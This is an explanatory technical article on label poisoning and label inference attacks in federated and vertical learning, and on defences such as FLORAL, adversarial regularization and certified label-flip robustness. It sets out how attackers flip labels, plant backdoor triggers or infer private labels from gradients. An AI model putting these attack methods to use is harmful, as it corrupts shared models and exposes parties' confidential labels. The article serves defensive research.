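# Adversarial training against label poisoning and label inference in federated and vertical learning

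## Two attacks on labels, and what adversarial training means against each

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by several parties, none of which hands over its raw data. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, trace the idea to Google's 2016 proposal for training models across millions of phones. Researchers soon extended it to small groups of organisations such as banks. The models discussed here learn from examples that each pair some features (a scan, a payment history) with a label, the answer the model should learn to give (cancer or no cancer, default or repayment).

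In federated and vertical learning, a participant who can change the labels can make the joint model err (label poisoning), and one who never sees them may still be able to work them out from the messages exchanged during training (label inference). Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model against a simulated attacker, is one proposed defence against both, but the term refers to rather different procedures in the two cases.

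### Who holds what

Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, illustrate the two main forms of federated learning with two hospitals. Suppose hospital A has medical records for a group of citizens and knows which of them have a certain disease, while hospital B, in another city, has the same kind of records and labels for other people. Horizontal federated learning suits this case because the hospitals have the same features for different samples. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends the updated copy to a server, which averages the copies and returns the result. Each hospital then has the whole model and can use it without the other.

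Suppose hospital A has CT scans of some patients and knows which of them have lung cancer, and hospital B has MRI scans of the same patients. This calls for vertical federated learning (VFL), in which the parties hold different features of the same samples and one party has the labels. Hospital A is the active party and hospital B is a passive party. In a commercial example, a car rental firm has plenty of risk labels but knows little about its customers, so it brings in a bank as the passive party. According to Fu and colleagues, the parties that supply features usually want money in return, since the finished model belongs to the party with the labels.

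The parties also divide the network. Each party runs a bottom model on its own features, and the active party runs a top model that turns the bottom models' outputs, called embeddings, into a prediction. The cut layer is where the network divides. With two parties, this form of VFL is the same as split learning. Some systems have no trainable top model, and the active party adds up the outputs it receives instead.

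### One round of vertical training

Before the first round the parties have to find the patients they have in common. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the shared identifiers and none of the others. Training then proceeds in rounds, which Liu and colleagues set out for $K$ parties, with party $K$ as the active one:

1. All parties take the same small batch of patients. Party $k$ runs its features $x_k$ through its bottom model $G_k$, with parameters $\theta_k$, to get the embedding $H_k = G_k(x_k;\theta_k)$. The passive parties send their embeddings to the active party.
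2. The active party feeds the embeddings into the top model $F$, with parameters $\psi$, and compares the prediction with the true labels $y$. The result is the loss $\ell = L(F(H_1,\dots,H_K;\psi),\,y)$, a number that grows with the error.
3. The active party updates the top model, and sends each passive party the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial H_k$, which describes how the loss would change if that party's embeddings changed a little.
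4. Each passive party applies the chain rule. For every patient in the batch it multiplies the gradient it has received by the derivative of that patient's embedding with respect to $\theta_k$. It then adds up the products and uses the sum to update its bottom model.

The parties repeat this until the loss stops falling. They must also work together after training, because a prediction for a new patient requires an embedding from every party.

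The active party uses the labels only in step 2 and never shares them. But the gradient in step 3 depends on them, and the passive party knows which patient each gradient belongs to. Surveys disagree about how much this matters. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) says VFL may offer stronger privacy than horizontal learning, because no party can see another's part of the model. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) considers VFL more exposed, because a horizontal participant receives a model averaged over many people and several parties, while a vertical participant exchanges messages about identified individuals in every round. For labels, the second view seems more accurate.

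### Changing labels and reading labels

In a label poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training labels so that the trained model makes as many mistakes as possible on new data. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, study the problem without reference to federated learning. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels and chooses the flips that do the most damage, which distinguishes poisoning from ordinary annotation errors. The attacker doesn't change the inputs, so inspecting the inputs alone won't reveal the attack.

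Label flipping is easy to attempt in horizontal learning. Every participant has its own labels and can flip them before local training begins, and the server does not see the flips because it receives only model updates. Bal and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the model's parameters. That is a strong assumption for a model trained in one place, but a horizontal participant meets it because the server sends it the shared model every round. However, the participant can flip only labels in its own share of the data, while the attacker of Bal and colleagues picks from the whole training set. The attack reduces accuracy for everyone who uses the shared model. In VFL, a passive party has no labels of its own to flip.

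In label inference, the attacker is a passive party and the victim is the active party. The attacker is usually assumed to be "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. Some attacks go further and tamper with the attacker's own training procedure. The attacker has its own features, the embeddings it computes from them, the gradients it gets back, and full control of its bottom model. Many attacks also assume that it already knows a few true labels, called auxiliary labels. This assumption is not demanding, since Fu and colleagues use a few dozen such labels and point out that a company could buy them from its employees.

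The attack can use the gradients during training or the trained bottom model afterwards. The later attack is worse in one respect, because a party that can infer labels from its bottom model can do so for people who were never in the training data. Yu and colleagues note that an attacker with auxiliary labels and access to its own trained bottom model can still succeed in systems that encrypt everything exchanged during training. *LEA* (2026) lists several earlier attacks in a table and adds another.

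Label inference breaches the confidentiality of the active party's labels. *LADSG* (2025) gives disease status and income level as examples of what a label may contain. The labels may also be the active party's main business asset, and Fu and colleagues imagine a passive party selling them or using them to set up a rival business. An honest-but-curious attacker does not change the joint model's accuracy, so the active party cannot detect the theft by monitoring its own results, whereas a victim of poisoning might detect the attack that way.

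### The min-max problem

Adversarial training became prominent as a defence against attacks that leave the training labels alone. An attacker alters a picture so slightly that a person would not notice, and the classifier gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the defence as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

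Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ for an input and its label drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the training, which finds parameters that keep that loss small. In practice, the defender alters each image in a batch by several steps of gradient ascent on the loss, bringing the change back into $S$ whenever it falls outside. The defender then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels.

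If the inner maximum is small for every input, no change within $S$ can fool the model. This guarantee covers only the changes in $S$, which the defender has to fix in advance, and it requires the true maximum, whereas gradient ascent finds only a good candidate. Mądry and colleagues restarted the ascent from many random points and found that it kept reaching similar losses, which is decent evidence that the candidates are close to the best that methods of this type can find on images. That evidence does not automatically carry over to labels.

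The template does carry over. Let $a$ be any move from a set $A$ of allowed ones, and $J$ whatever quantity the attacker wants large and the defender wants small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a\in A}\ J(\theta,a)$$

For label poisoning, the moves are label sets $\tilde y$ that differ from the given labels $y$ in $k$ places. With $n$ training examples and a model $f_\theta$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde y:\ \#\{i:\ \tilde y_i\neq y_i\}=k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\tilde y_i\big).$$

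Bal and colleagues start from a formula of this kind, which they call naive, and replace it with a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the model pursue different objectives. One of their objections to the formula is the size of the attacker's search for the best set of label flips. With 1,000 examples and 50 flips, there are about $10^{85}$ possible sets, and the attacker can't follow a gradient from one to the next.

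Training on flipped labels also differs from training on altered inputs in what the model learns. An altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a model that fits it has learned something true. A model that fitted every flipped label would be a bad model, because those labels are false. Training on flips therefore has to work indirectly, by producing a decision boundary that a few wrong labels cannot move very far.

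Against inference, the simulated attacker changes nothing at all. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, designed the scheme for membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training set. They train a classifier $f$ together with an attack model $h$:

$$\min_{f}\Big(L_D(f)+\lambda\,\max_{h}\,G_f(h)\Big)$$

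$L_D(f)$ is the ordinary loss on the training data $D$, $G_f(h)$ is the attacker's gain, which rises as $h$ guesses better, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of privacy relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several steps that improve $h$ and one step that improves $f$ on both terms. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a variant of split learning, using a simulated attacker trained to reconstruct the clients' images from their embeddings. To protect labels, the defender would instead train $h$ to predict the label from the embedding or the gradient.

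This last case is harder than the two it borrows from. A classifier does not need to encode whether a record was in the training set, so in principle that information can be hidden while the model still classifies well. The label, however, is what the model has to predict, and an embedding that carried no information about it would be perfectly private but useless to the top model. Splitting the network between parties adds another difficulty. Only the active party has the true labels needed to score the simulated attacker, while the suspected attacker holds the bottom model that needs to change.

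Researchers use the term "adversarial training" loosely. Yu and colleagues apply it to a method that lowers the statistical correlation between embeddings and labels without simulating an attacker. The table is limited to the narrower meaning.

| What the defender trains against | The simulated attacker's move | When the real attack comes | What the defender measures | Formulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
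| Perturbed inputs | A small change to an input, from a fixed set | When the trained model is in use | Accuracy on perturbed test inputs | Mądry and colleagues |
| Flipped training labels | A change to $k$ labels in the training set | Before or during training | Accuracy on correctly labelled test data, after training on poisoned labels | Bal and colleagues |
| A simulated inference attacker | A guess at private data from what the model gives away | During or after training | The attacker's success, beside accuracy on the task | Nasr and colleagues; Li and colleagues |

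### Measuring success

"Robust accuracy" usually means accuracy on perturbed test inputs, but Bal and colleagues use it to mean the accuracy of a model trained on poisoned labels and tested on correct ones. They don't attack the test set because any damage is already in the model. They also report clean accuracy, from training and testing on correct labels, which shows how much the defence lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of labels flipped and the rule for choosing them, because flipping a random tenth of the labels is a much milder test than flipping the most influential tenth.

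Attack accuracy, the share of private labels that the attacker recovers, measures how well a defence against label inference works, and lower is better. Task accuracy cannot show this, but it should be reported too because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a model whose output does not depend on its input leaks nothing but is useless. Attack accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. In their membership setting, with equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing is right half the time, so 50% is as private as a model can get. Labels are seldom so evenly split. If one patient in ten is ill, an attacker who always answers "healthy" scores 90% without learning anything about any patient. A better baseline is what the passive party could predict from its own features and auxiliary labels if it had never joined the training, since no defence can remove that knowledge.

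All of these figures depend on the attack used to obtain them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen published defences against perturbed inputs, using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. They substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every defence, even though nearly all had been published with some adaptive evaluation. A common fault was reusing an attack tailored to an earlier defence without refitting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that if the attack used in adversarial training does not reliably find the model's weak spots, the model will not withstand a stronger attack.

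That evidence concerns images, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to labels. A real attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack, so Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence built around one fixed attack will eventually break. They propose training against the strongest possible attacker. This works in theory, but in practice the simulated attacker $h$ is a network of a particular size, trained for a limited number of steps on particular data, and a real attacker can use a larger network or more auxiliary labels. A real attacker may also exploit a different source of leakage. *LADSG* separates leakage through gradients from leakage through the trained bottom model, and training against a simulated attacker that uses only gradients does not prepare the defender for a passive party that fine-tunes its bottom model after training is over. Poisoning presents a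 similar problem, because an attacker who knows which labels the defender's simulation tends to flip can flip others.

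## Training a classifier on labels flipped by a simulated attacker: FLORAL

FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning) is a defence that Bal and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It trains a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler classifier than a neural network, and flips a small new set of training labels in each round. Bal and colleagues believe it is the first use of adversarial training specifically against label poisoning.

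### Support vectors and the attacks on them

An SVM sorts inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by drawing a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. In the kernel version the boundary can be curved. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. Bal and colleagues use $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then a weighted vote of the training points:

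$$f_\lambda(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j y_j\,k(x,x_j)+b\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_j$ of training point $j$ is its dual variable, and $b$ is a constant. Training finds the weights by solving what is known as the dual problem, with $K_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)$:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda_j\,y_iy_jK_{ij}-\sum_i\lambda_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_i\lambda_i=0,\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le C$$

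The equality requires the two classes to have the same total weight, and $C$ caps the weight of any single point. Points well on the correct side of the boundary get weight 0, so only the remaining points, the support vectors, determine the boundary. Any point inside the margin or on the wrong side gets the full weight $C$.

An attacker who knows the dual variables therefore knows which labels matter. According to Bal and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues first analysed label poisoning of SVMs in 2012 and found that a small number of flips severely degraded them. In the same year, Xiao and colleagues framed the attack as a two-level optimisation problem, in which the attacker picks flips within a budget and the SVM is then trained on the resulting labels. Later work extended this to models whose parameters the attacker can't see. Three attacks from this literature, alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA,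 look for flips that maximise the difference in error between a classifier trained on the poisoned labels and one trained on the clean labels.

Most earlier defences tried to repair or discount the labels, and Bal and colleagues compare FLORAL with four of them. LN-SVM corrects the kernel matrix, assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Curie clusters the data and removes points that look poisoned, LS-SVM relabels points based on their nearest neighbours, and K-LID gives suspicious points less weight.

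### From the min-max formula to a two-level game

The solution to the plain min-max formula is the model with the smallest loss under the worst $k$ flips. An SVM's loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,g(x))$, where $g(x)$ is the score before its sign is taken. For a positive point with score 3, far on the correct side, a flip raises the loss from 0 to 4. For one near the boundary, with score 0.5, a flip raises the loss only from 0.5 to 1.5. The attacker in the formula therefore always flips the points farthest from the boundary. Bal and colleagues object that such flips are easy to spot and that SVMs with a cap $C$ tolerate outliers fairly well, whereas flips among the support vectors would do more harm.

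They also object that both sides ultimately care about errors on new data, not the loss. The hinge loss is only an upper bound on those errors, so an attacker who raises the bound may cause few actual mistakes. A cleverer attacker would work out how the retrained SVM would respond to each set of flips, but that requires the enormous search described earlier.

FLORAL's attacker follows a simple rule and flips the labels of the $k$ points with the largest dual variables. If $u_i=1$ marks a flipped label and $u_i=0$ an untouched one, the game is

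$$\min_\lambda\ \tfrac12\lambda^\top\tilde Q\lambda-\mathbf 1^\top\lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y(\lambda)^\top\lambda=0,\quad 0\le\lambda\le C,$$

$$\text{where } \tilde y_i(\lambda)=y_i(1-2u_i)\ \text{ and } u \text{ maximises } \lambda^\top u \text{ with exactly } k \text{ flips.}$$

$\tilde Q$ has the entries $\tilde y_i\tilde y_jK_{ij}$, so the model solves the ordinary SVM problem, but with the attacker's labels. The model and the attacker play a Stackelberg game, in which the model (the leader) commits to its parameters and the attacker (the follower) responds to them. The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker maximises the total weight of the points it flips, while the model minimises the SVM objective.

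The rule reduces the search to a sort, but the simulated attacker is no longer a worst-case attacker. The paper does not prove that the $k$ points with the largest weights are the $k$ most damaging ones to flip, and when many points have the maximum weight $C$, the ranking cannot distinguish between them.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Rank the training points by their current dual variables, take the top $B$, and pick $k$ of those at random.
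2. Flip the labels of the chosen points. All other points have the labels they came with, so flips from earlier rounds lapse unless the same points come up again.
3. Take a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, which gives $z=\lambda-\eta(\tilde Q\lambda-\mathbf 1)$.
4. Project $z$ onto the constraints, meaning replace it with the nearest set of weights that lie between 0 and $C$ and balance under the new labels.

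The random draw reflects the attacker's limited budget and lowers the risk that training gets stuck in a poor solution. In the algorithm, $k$ should be much smaller than $B$, but the experiments use $B=2k$. Training begins with one warm-up round because the dual variables all start at 0 and so can't be ranked.

The projection sets $\lambda_i$ to $z_i-\mu\tilde y_i$, cut off at 0 and $C$, with one number $\mu$ chosen so that the $\lambda_i$ have the same total in each class. For large datasets, Bal and colleagues find $\mu$ by repeated approximation.

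### One round by hand

This example uses six training points with $C=1$, $B=2$ and $k=1$, and omits the gradient step to make the effect of the flip easy to see.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| Dual variable before | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label after the flip | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Dual variable after | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

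Before the flip, each class has a total weight of 1.2. Points 3 and 4 have the largest dual variables. If the random draw picks point 3, flipping its label leaves the positive class with a weight of 0.2 and the negative class with 2.2. To restore the balance, the projection adds the same amount $m$ to the weight of every positive point and subtracts $m$ from that of every negative point, keeping each weight between 0 and 1. The two positive points then have a total weight of $0.2+2m$. Point 5 already has a weight of 0, so only the other three negative points decrease, and the negative total is $2.2-3m$. The totals are equal at $m=0.4$, which gives the last row of the table, with a weight of 1.0 in each class.

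The flipped point's weight has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. Any flipped point with a positive weight loses some of it, because the flip moves the point into the class whose total weight is then too large. But points 4 and 6, whose labels were not flipped, also lose 0.4, and point 1's weight rises from zero. The projection spreads influence over more points and does not single out the false label.

The gradient step works in the opposite direction by adding $\eta(1-\tilde y_i g(x_i))$ to each dual variable, where $g$ is computed without the constant $b$. This raises the weight of points that the model currently fits badly, which usually include newly flipped points. The effect would be tiny in this example because Bal and colleagues use learning rates $\eta$ between 0.0001 and 0.0007.

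In the next round, point 3 gets its positive label back. Points 2 and 3 now share the largest weight, so the simulated attacker will flip the label of one of them. Over many rounds, the attacker flips the labels of different influential points, so a model that relies heavily on one of them will eventually be trained with that point's label flipped.

### What the stability theorem covers

The main theorem gives conditions for converging to an equilibrium of the game, a set of dual variables $\hat\lambda$ that another round of flipping and training would leave unchanged. If the learning rate is small enough and training starts close enough to $\hat\lambda$, the dual variables stay close to $\hat\lambda$ and converge to it. This holds because the ranking of the top $k$ points doesn't change near the equilibrium, so the attacker flips the same labels every round and training becomes ordinary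 SVM training on a fixed set of labels.

That argument assumes the attacker always picks the top $k$ points. The algorithm instead draws $k$ points at random from the top $B$, so its labels keep changing and the theorem does not directly apply. The proof also assumes no ties at the equilibrium, but ties are likely on poisoned data because every point the SVM fails to fit has the same weight $C$.

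Another proposition guarantees convergence from any starting point, but the experiments did not meet its condition. With the kernel and learning rates that Bal and colleagues used, the condition requires more than 5,000 support vectors with weights strictly between 0 and $C$ for each flipped label. One of their training sets has 500 points, and the largest has 20,000 with at least 250 flips. Training may well converge anyway, but the proposition doesn't establish it. Neither result covers accuracy or how many poisoned labels the finished model can withstand, so the case for FLORAL rests on experiments.

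### Results on Moon and IMDB

Moon is a synthetic dataset of 2,000 points in the plane, forming two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 of them. To poison the labels, they trained a linear classifier on clean data and flipped the labels of the points farthest from its boundary. This attack is closer to the easily spotted kind that they criticise in the min-max formula than to the one FLORAL simulates. It still damages an ordinary SVM badly.

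The table gives accuracy at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over five splits of the data. The paper also lists peak accuracy during training, but a defender would need clean labels to find that peak. NN is a small neural network, and NN-PGD is the same network trained on adversarially perturbed inputs, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives the highest accuracy among LN-SVM, Curie, LS-SVM and K-LID in each row.

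| Labels flipped (Moon) | FLORAL | Plain SVM | NN | NN-PGD | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 77.1 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 | 72.1 |

FLORAL clearly leads from 15% upwards and is roughly level with the best alternatives below that. It also scores higher at 15% than at 10%, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

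IMDB is a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the reviews, and used it to convert each review into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. They trained FLORAL and the other SVMs on the embeddings of 20,000 reviews. The attack flipped the labels of the reviews that most influenced a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean labels, as measured by the gradient of its loss with respect to the input.

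| Labels flipped (IMDB) | FLORAL | Plain SVM | RoBERTa | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.13 | 91.13 | 91.10 | 91.15 |
| 10% | 90.39 | 90.39 | 90.31 | 90.39 |
| 25% | 88.96 | 88.86 | 86.12 | 88.88 |
| 30% | 88.01 | 87.92 | 83.57 | 87.97 |
| 35% | 87.13 | 86.60 | 80.53 | 87.00 |
| 40% | 86.36 | 85.84 | 77.17 | 85.94 |

### Where the gain comes from

On IMDB at 40% poisoning, FLORAL beats RoBERTa by 9.2 points, which Bal and colleagues present as a large improvement. Replacing RoBERTa's own classifier with a plain SVM accounts for 8.7 of those points, and the simulated attacker adds only the remaining 0.5. The comparison with the plain SVM fairly isolates the attacker's effect, because Bal and colleagues trained that SVM with the same algorithm but turned off the label flipping.

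Even the 8.7 points may overstate how much an SVM can help a defender. The paper does not specify whether the embeddings came from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean or poisoned labels. If the labels were clean, the SVMs used features that a defender with only poisoned data could not have produced, while the RoBERTa model they are compared with did not have the benefit of clean labels.

The simulated attacker helps more on Moon, where FLORAL beats the plain SVM by 9.4 points at both 15% and 20% poisoning and by 5.1 points at 25%. Some of that gain may come from tuning, since Bal and colleagues tried simulated attackers that flip 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25% of the training labels and reported the best setting. They also gave the competing methods LN-SVM, Curie and LS-SVM an advantage by supplying each with the true share of poisoned labels.

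They give two explanations for why flipping helps. On clean data, the model learns not to depend on a few labels. On already poisoned data, the flips also undo some of the damage, because with two classes a second flip restores the true label. On the Moon dataset, they found that FLORAL restored 25 to 35% of the poisoned labels this way.

The 25 to 35% figure alone does not show whether FLORAL finds false labels better than chance. A simulation that flipped a random quarter of all labels would restore about a quarter of the poisoned ones in any given round, while corrupting a quarter of the correct ones. A comparison with chance requires knowing how many labels FLORAL was flipping when the figure was measured and how many correct labels it corrupted. The paper reports neither number alongside the figure.

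On clean data, FLORAL is 0.2 points less accurate than the plain SVM on Moon and no less accurate on IMDB. This depends on the budget $B$, though. In a separate sensitivity test on Moon, small budgets worked best on clean data, because more flips made the model worse, and larger budgets worked better as the share of poisoned labels rose. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned therefore has to guess which budget to use. The results also depend on the kernel settings. With $C=100$ and $\gamma=10$, Curie was more accurate than FLORAL at 25% poisoning (74.4% against 72.0%).

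Adversarial training on inputs was an unreliable substitute. NN-PGD did well on Moon with 15% and 20% of the labels flipped, but its accuracy dropped to 65.5% at 25%, barely better than the same network without adversarial training. On handwritten digits it was worse than the ordinary network at low poisoning levels, with 94.9% accuracy against 98.2% when 5% of the labels were flipped. This is probably because the method teaches the network to give the same answer for every small variation of an input, so a false label affects all the images close to the mislabelled one. *Nrat*, a paper on adversarial training with mislabelled data, also reports that performance typically falls as the share of wrong labels grows.

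### Other attacks

Bal and colleagues ran further tests on Moon and on MNIST-1vs7, which contains the 1s and 7s from a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the table, "Top-$k$" is FLORAL's own simulated attack, used this time to poison the training data. The figures are again final accuracies in per cent.

| Attack and data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
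| Top-$k$, MNIST | 10% | 97.8 | 92.0 | 97.7 |
| Top-$k$, MNIST | 25% | 83.0 | 74.1 | 82.2 |
| alfa-tilt, MNIST | 10% | 98.2 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| alfa-tilt, MNIST | 25% | 78.8 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| alfa-tilt, Moon | 10% | 92.8 | 88.6 | 93.0 |
| alfa-tilt, Moon | 25% | 82.4 | 72.2 | 79.1 |
| alfa, Moon | 10% | 90.2 | 89.3 | 95.4 |
| alfa, Moon | 25% | 76.3 | 75.0 | 74.1 |
| LFA, Moon | 10% | 93.7 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
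| LFA, Moon | 25% | 90.3 | 82.2 | 90.6 |

FLORAL beats the plain SVM in every row, so it also helps against attacks it wasn't trained on. Its advantage over the other defences is much less consistent. LS-SVM is five points better against alfa with 10% of labels flipped. It is also marginally better against LFA at 25%, which Bal and colleagues attribute to LS-SVM being designed for that attack, but they note that it reaches only 88.1% on clean Moon data. Perhaps the strongest argument for FLORAL is that it rarely does badly, while each of the other defences does poorly in at least one setting. For example, LS-SVM reaches only 52.6% against alfa-tilt on MNIST at 25%.

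All of these attacks predate FLORAL or come from its own training loop, and none is an adaptive attack on it. Bal and colleagues say that its efficacy may vary under other attacks. An adaptive attacker might, for instance, leave the heaviest support vectors alone and flip labels just outside the top $B$, which the simulated attacker seldom flips. We don't know whether that would work, but adaptive attacks have weakened many defences against perturbed inputs, including all those that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

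### Certificates instead of simulated attacks

A different kind of defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that a prediction cannot change. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, proposed one for label flips. Imagine flipping every training label independently with probability $q$, training a classifier on the result, and recording its prediction for one test point. Repeat this for all possible outcomes of the random flips, and let the majority decide. If the winning answer has a share $p$ of the vote, no attacker can change it by flipping $r$ labels, as long as

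$$r\ \le\ \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\!\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

The guarantee holds because the random flips mask the attacker's. Two training sets that differ in $r$ labels produce similar collections of noisy training sets, so a large majority on one must remain a majority on the other. With $q=0.3$ and $p=0.99$, the right-hand side is about 4.8, so the prediction is safe against any 4 flips. With $q=0.1$ and the same majority, it is about 0.9, so the prediction isn't guaranteed to survive even one flip. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for a given majority but makes a large majority harder to reach.

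Training all those classifiers is infeasible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them calculate a lower bound on $p$ without sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty. The classifier needs good features, which should not be learned from the possibly poisoned labels. They use features learned from other classes or without labels, which avoids the doubt about FLORAL's embeddings.

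With a training set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, flipping at most 23 labels per test image was enough to change an undefended network's answer on more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier was correct, and provably immune to 23 flips, on 81.3% of the test images. This standard is demanding because the attacker may choose a different set of flips for each test image. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten classes, certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips and above chance up to 427, about 1% of the training set.

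Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with this method and found FLORAL more accurate throughout. On MNIST with the least noise they tried ($q=0.1$), the smoothed classifier scored 97.3% on clean data and 70.6% with a quarter of the labels flipped, compared with 99.1% and 83.0% for FLORAL. On Moon it scored only 55.7% even with clean labels, which they attribute to the linear classifier being too simple for the data. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not the certificate, which is randomised smoothing's main benefit. The two methods also suit different levels of attack, since FLORAL's advantage appears when 15% or more of the labels are false, while the CIFAR-10 certificates only cover attacks on up to around 1% of labels.

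*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) later derived the first exact certificates for neural networks against label flips. They give the true number of flips a prediction can withstand rather than a safe underestimate. Because a sufficiently wide network behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel, the method, LabelCert, can use the dual problem that FLORAL builds on to certify predictions. The calculation is so slow that it is practical for only a few hundred training points.

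In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which the calculation takes polynomial time, which makes it practical for common image datasets. They combine it with an older technique that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. Suppose eleven classifiers vote 8 to 3. If a single flipped label could change any classifier's vote, three flips would reverse the result, so the guarantee covers only two. But if an exact certificate shows that each classifier needs at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 60, and the guarantee covers 59. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with exact certificates withstood up to 26.5% more flips, in the median, than a thousand parts without them. The exact certificates apply to infinitely wide networks,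 an idealisation of the networks used in practice.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite FLORAL among empirical defences that, as a group, often rely on heuristics and have failed under adaptive attacks. The studies they cite for those failures all predate FLORAL and so did not test it, but the failures are still a reason for caution.

### Data held in one place

In all of these experiments, one party held every training point and label, and FLORAL requires this. Each round ranks the dual variables of the whole training set, balances the two classes across the set, and uses the similarity between any two training points. No party in a horizontal federation has access to all of this data. A client could run FLORAL on its own share, but a client that flips labels on purpose has no reason to, and the server would still average its update with everyone else's.

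## Preparing federated clients with artificial label noise

Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2023), in *Label noise analysis meets adversarial training*, proposed a defence that each client in a horizontal federation can run on its own data. The client trains on artificial wrong labels, much as FLORAL trains on flipped ones, so that real wrong labels will do less harm later. As with FLORAL, malicious clients have no reason to take part, which limits what the defence can do without help from the server.

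### How one client's flips reach everyone

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard attack. The attackers agree on a source class and a target class, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each attacker relabels all its spam as legitimate, leaves the messages unchanged, and then runs the same training code as every other client.

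Flipping labels between two classes takes no expertise and very little computation, and the attacker's update looks much like an honest client's because their labels agree on every other class. Attackers who only want a worse model can instead flip labels at random or across all classes. In a related attack, called a backdoor, they add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training inputs and give those inputs whatever labels they choose. The trained model then behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger.

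### Three kinds of label noise

Hallaji and colleagues work on intrusion detection, where a model classifies network traffic as normal or hostile. According to their abstract, a "generative adversarial scheme" injects artificial label noise resembling label flipping and backdoor attacks into the clients' models. In such schemes, one network usually learns to produce artificial data while another learns to distinguish it from real data, but the abstract doesn't describe the networks or their losses. The clients also use noisy-label classifiers, which are designed to learn from data with some wrong labels.

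The abstract states that three mechanisms can generate all poisoned labels, without naming them. They are probably the three that research on noisy labels commonly distinguishes. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the true label and $\tilde y$ for the recorded one, these are:

- **Noise completely at random.** Every label has the same chance of being wrong, $P(\tilde y\neq y)=\gamma$.
- **Class-dependent noise.** The chance depends on the true class, $P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)=T_{ij}$. A 7 may often pass for a 1 but hardly ever for an 8.
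- **Input-dependent noise.** The chance also depends on the input, $P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i,\,x)$, as when annotators mislabel only the blurred pictures.

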